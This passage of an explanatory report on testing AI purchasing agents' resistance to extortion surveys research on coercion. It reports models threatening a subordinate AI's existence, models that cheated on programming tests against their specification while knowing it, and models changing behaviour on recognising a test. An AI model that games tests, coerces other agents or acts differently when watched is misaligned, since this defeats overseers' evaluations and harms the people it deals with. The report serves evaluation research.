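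The developer can separate the effect of the extortionists' records from the effect of its own review by varying the two independently. In each setting, half of the runs would include a statement that the developer reviews the agent's replies. If refusal depends on the extortionists' records, the agent is responding to reputation. If it depends on the developer's review, the test results will overstate how well the agent resists threats in use.

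The agent may suspect a test even if nobody mentions it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. A developer can run the same search and compare payment rates with and without the runs it flags. A low count is some evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, but not proof, since a model can suspect one without writing that down.

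### How current models respond to pressure

The closest evidence on current models comes from other tasks. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructing one agent to coerce another into approving a flawed proposal raised approval by only 5.7 percentage points on average, and part of that increase may come from the extra chances to approve. When the reviewing agents rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their decision.

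Those reviewers had a written policy to apply. Pressure worked much more often when the same study had pairs of agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The agent applying pressure got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, while 44.7% ended with no meeting. The second figure may be too high, because these negotiations had a limit of 8 turns and the others had 12. Most of the runs that ended without a meeting had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, which tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding. These results are a reason to measure a purchasing agent's losses as well as its payments, since holding out can lose a deal that both sides need.

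Jung and colleagues also had models play 30 rounds against the extortionate strategies that Press and Dyson described. The reasoning models tended to stop cooperating, which left both sides with low scores. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with the two kinds of opponent from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder didn't help Llama, but the Qwen result shows that instructions can supply some of the foresight that training left out, at least in a small reasoning model.

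A high score on a general cooperation benchmark may be a poor sign that an agent resists threats. In Cobben and colleagues' versions of Chicken, models chose the actions with the best combined outcome 77% of the time on average, ranging from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Backing down counts as success in these scenarios because it prevents the collision, but an agent that backed down as readily when an extortionist threatened it would pay him.

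### How often AI agents make threats

The purchasing agent may receive threats from other AI agents as well as from people. A July 2026 benchmark measured how readily models threaten a subordinate without being told to. The model being tested needs another AI worker, Atlas, to complete a simple office task, and Atlas politely refuses. The model can ask again, report failure or claim success. In the standard version, the model has no formal authority over Atlas.

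Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. In a later rerun, two Claude models did so in 1 of 60. Threats were more common when the models had formal authority. When the models weren't shown the scale used to score their messages, the four non-Claude models made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations as colleagues and 166 of 240 as managers. When instructed not to coerce, none of the models made any.

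The researchers designed the benchmark to bring out coercion, and it covers only one fictional company, so the results don't show how often agents make threats in ordinary work. The benchmark also didn't test whether the models would carry out their threats. Still, the results give developers reason to include AI counterparts among the simulated extortionists, and to expect the threat rate to depend on which models the suppliers use and how they instruct them.

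### Threats meant to improve answers

Some users threaten models, hoping to get better work. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether this works on two sets of difficult questions. Threats generally made no significant difference to accuracy, although they changed results on individual questions in ways that were hard to predict.

Kumar and Dobariya found similarly small effects. They told four models that a wrong answer would lead to their environment being "wiped and permanently terminated". Compared with a neutral prompt, the threat raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for GPT-5 nano, and lowered it by 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The threat affected length more, making Flash Lite's answers about 31% longer.

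These experiments reveal little about resistance to extortion, because the threat demands something the model is already trying to do. Ozer and Nti's study comes closer to testing this, since their models could pass every test only by breaking a rule. Threatening shutdown barely changed how often the three models that cheated in the main study did so, from 68% without pressure to 67% with the threat. Telling them that they had repeatedly failed and been criticised raised the rate to 86%. An agent that withstands threats to itself could still give in to threats against its owner, or to a long series of complaints, so the developer should test each of these separately.

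### Why stated views on decision theory don't settle behaviour

Asking a model about blackmail takes less compute than running hundreds of simulated threats. Oesterheld and other researchers published a benchmark in 2024 that covers Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some of its questions test whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends. Others are about what the model itself would do, and the answers show whether it agrees more with evidential decision theory (EDT) or with CDT.

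More capable models tend to favour EDT on this benchmark. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Across models from many developers, the correlation between skill on the benchmark and rejection of CDT is about 0.8. These results do not by themselves show that newer models are less likely to pay blackmailers.

A high score on the benchmark doesn't show that a model would refuse to pay a blackmailer, because most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). A model could score well by rejecting CDT and still pay, as followers of EDT do in Mechanical Blackmail.

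Even a model that consistently followed one theory might pay in one setting and refuse in the other, because its choice also depends on its assumptions about how the extortionist picks targets and on how far ahead it plans.

The answers also depend on the wording. In one informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the usual way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Some questions on the benchmark don't clearly measure attitudes. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as favouring CDT, although someone who rejected CDT might also think no warning was necessary.

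A model's stated views can change along with its behaviour, as they did when Kimi K2.6 learned to defect against its copies, but they can also differ greatly from it. Ozer and Nti first asked models about 200 workplace dilemmas in which they could take an improper shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, then cheated in 103 of the 120 programming runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equally good answers and never cheated, so they couldn't be told apart from GPT-5.6 Sol by their answers. The cheating was not an oversight, because in 97% of the runs where it occurred, including those of two models added later, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification.

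*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reduces this problem by making models perform the tasks they choose. The equivalent in a test of threats is a simulated account that actually loses the money and an outage that actually stops the agent from placing orders.

The developer should also run the test with the exact instructions customers will use. When Ozer and Nti told the model to follow the specification over a contradictory test and to report the conflict, cheating fell to zero across all 280 runs. An agent that gives in half the time under vague instructions might refuse reliably under a clear rule, but an owner's careless edit to that rule could undo the refusal.
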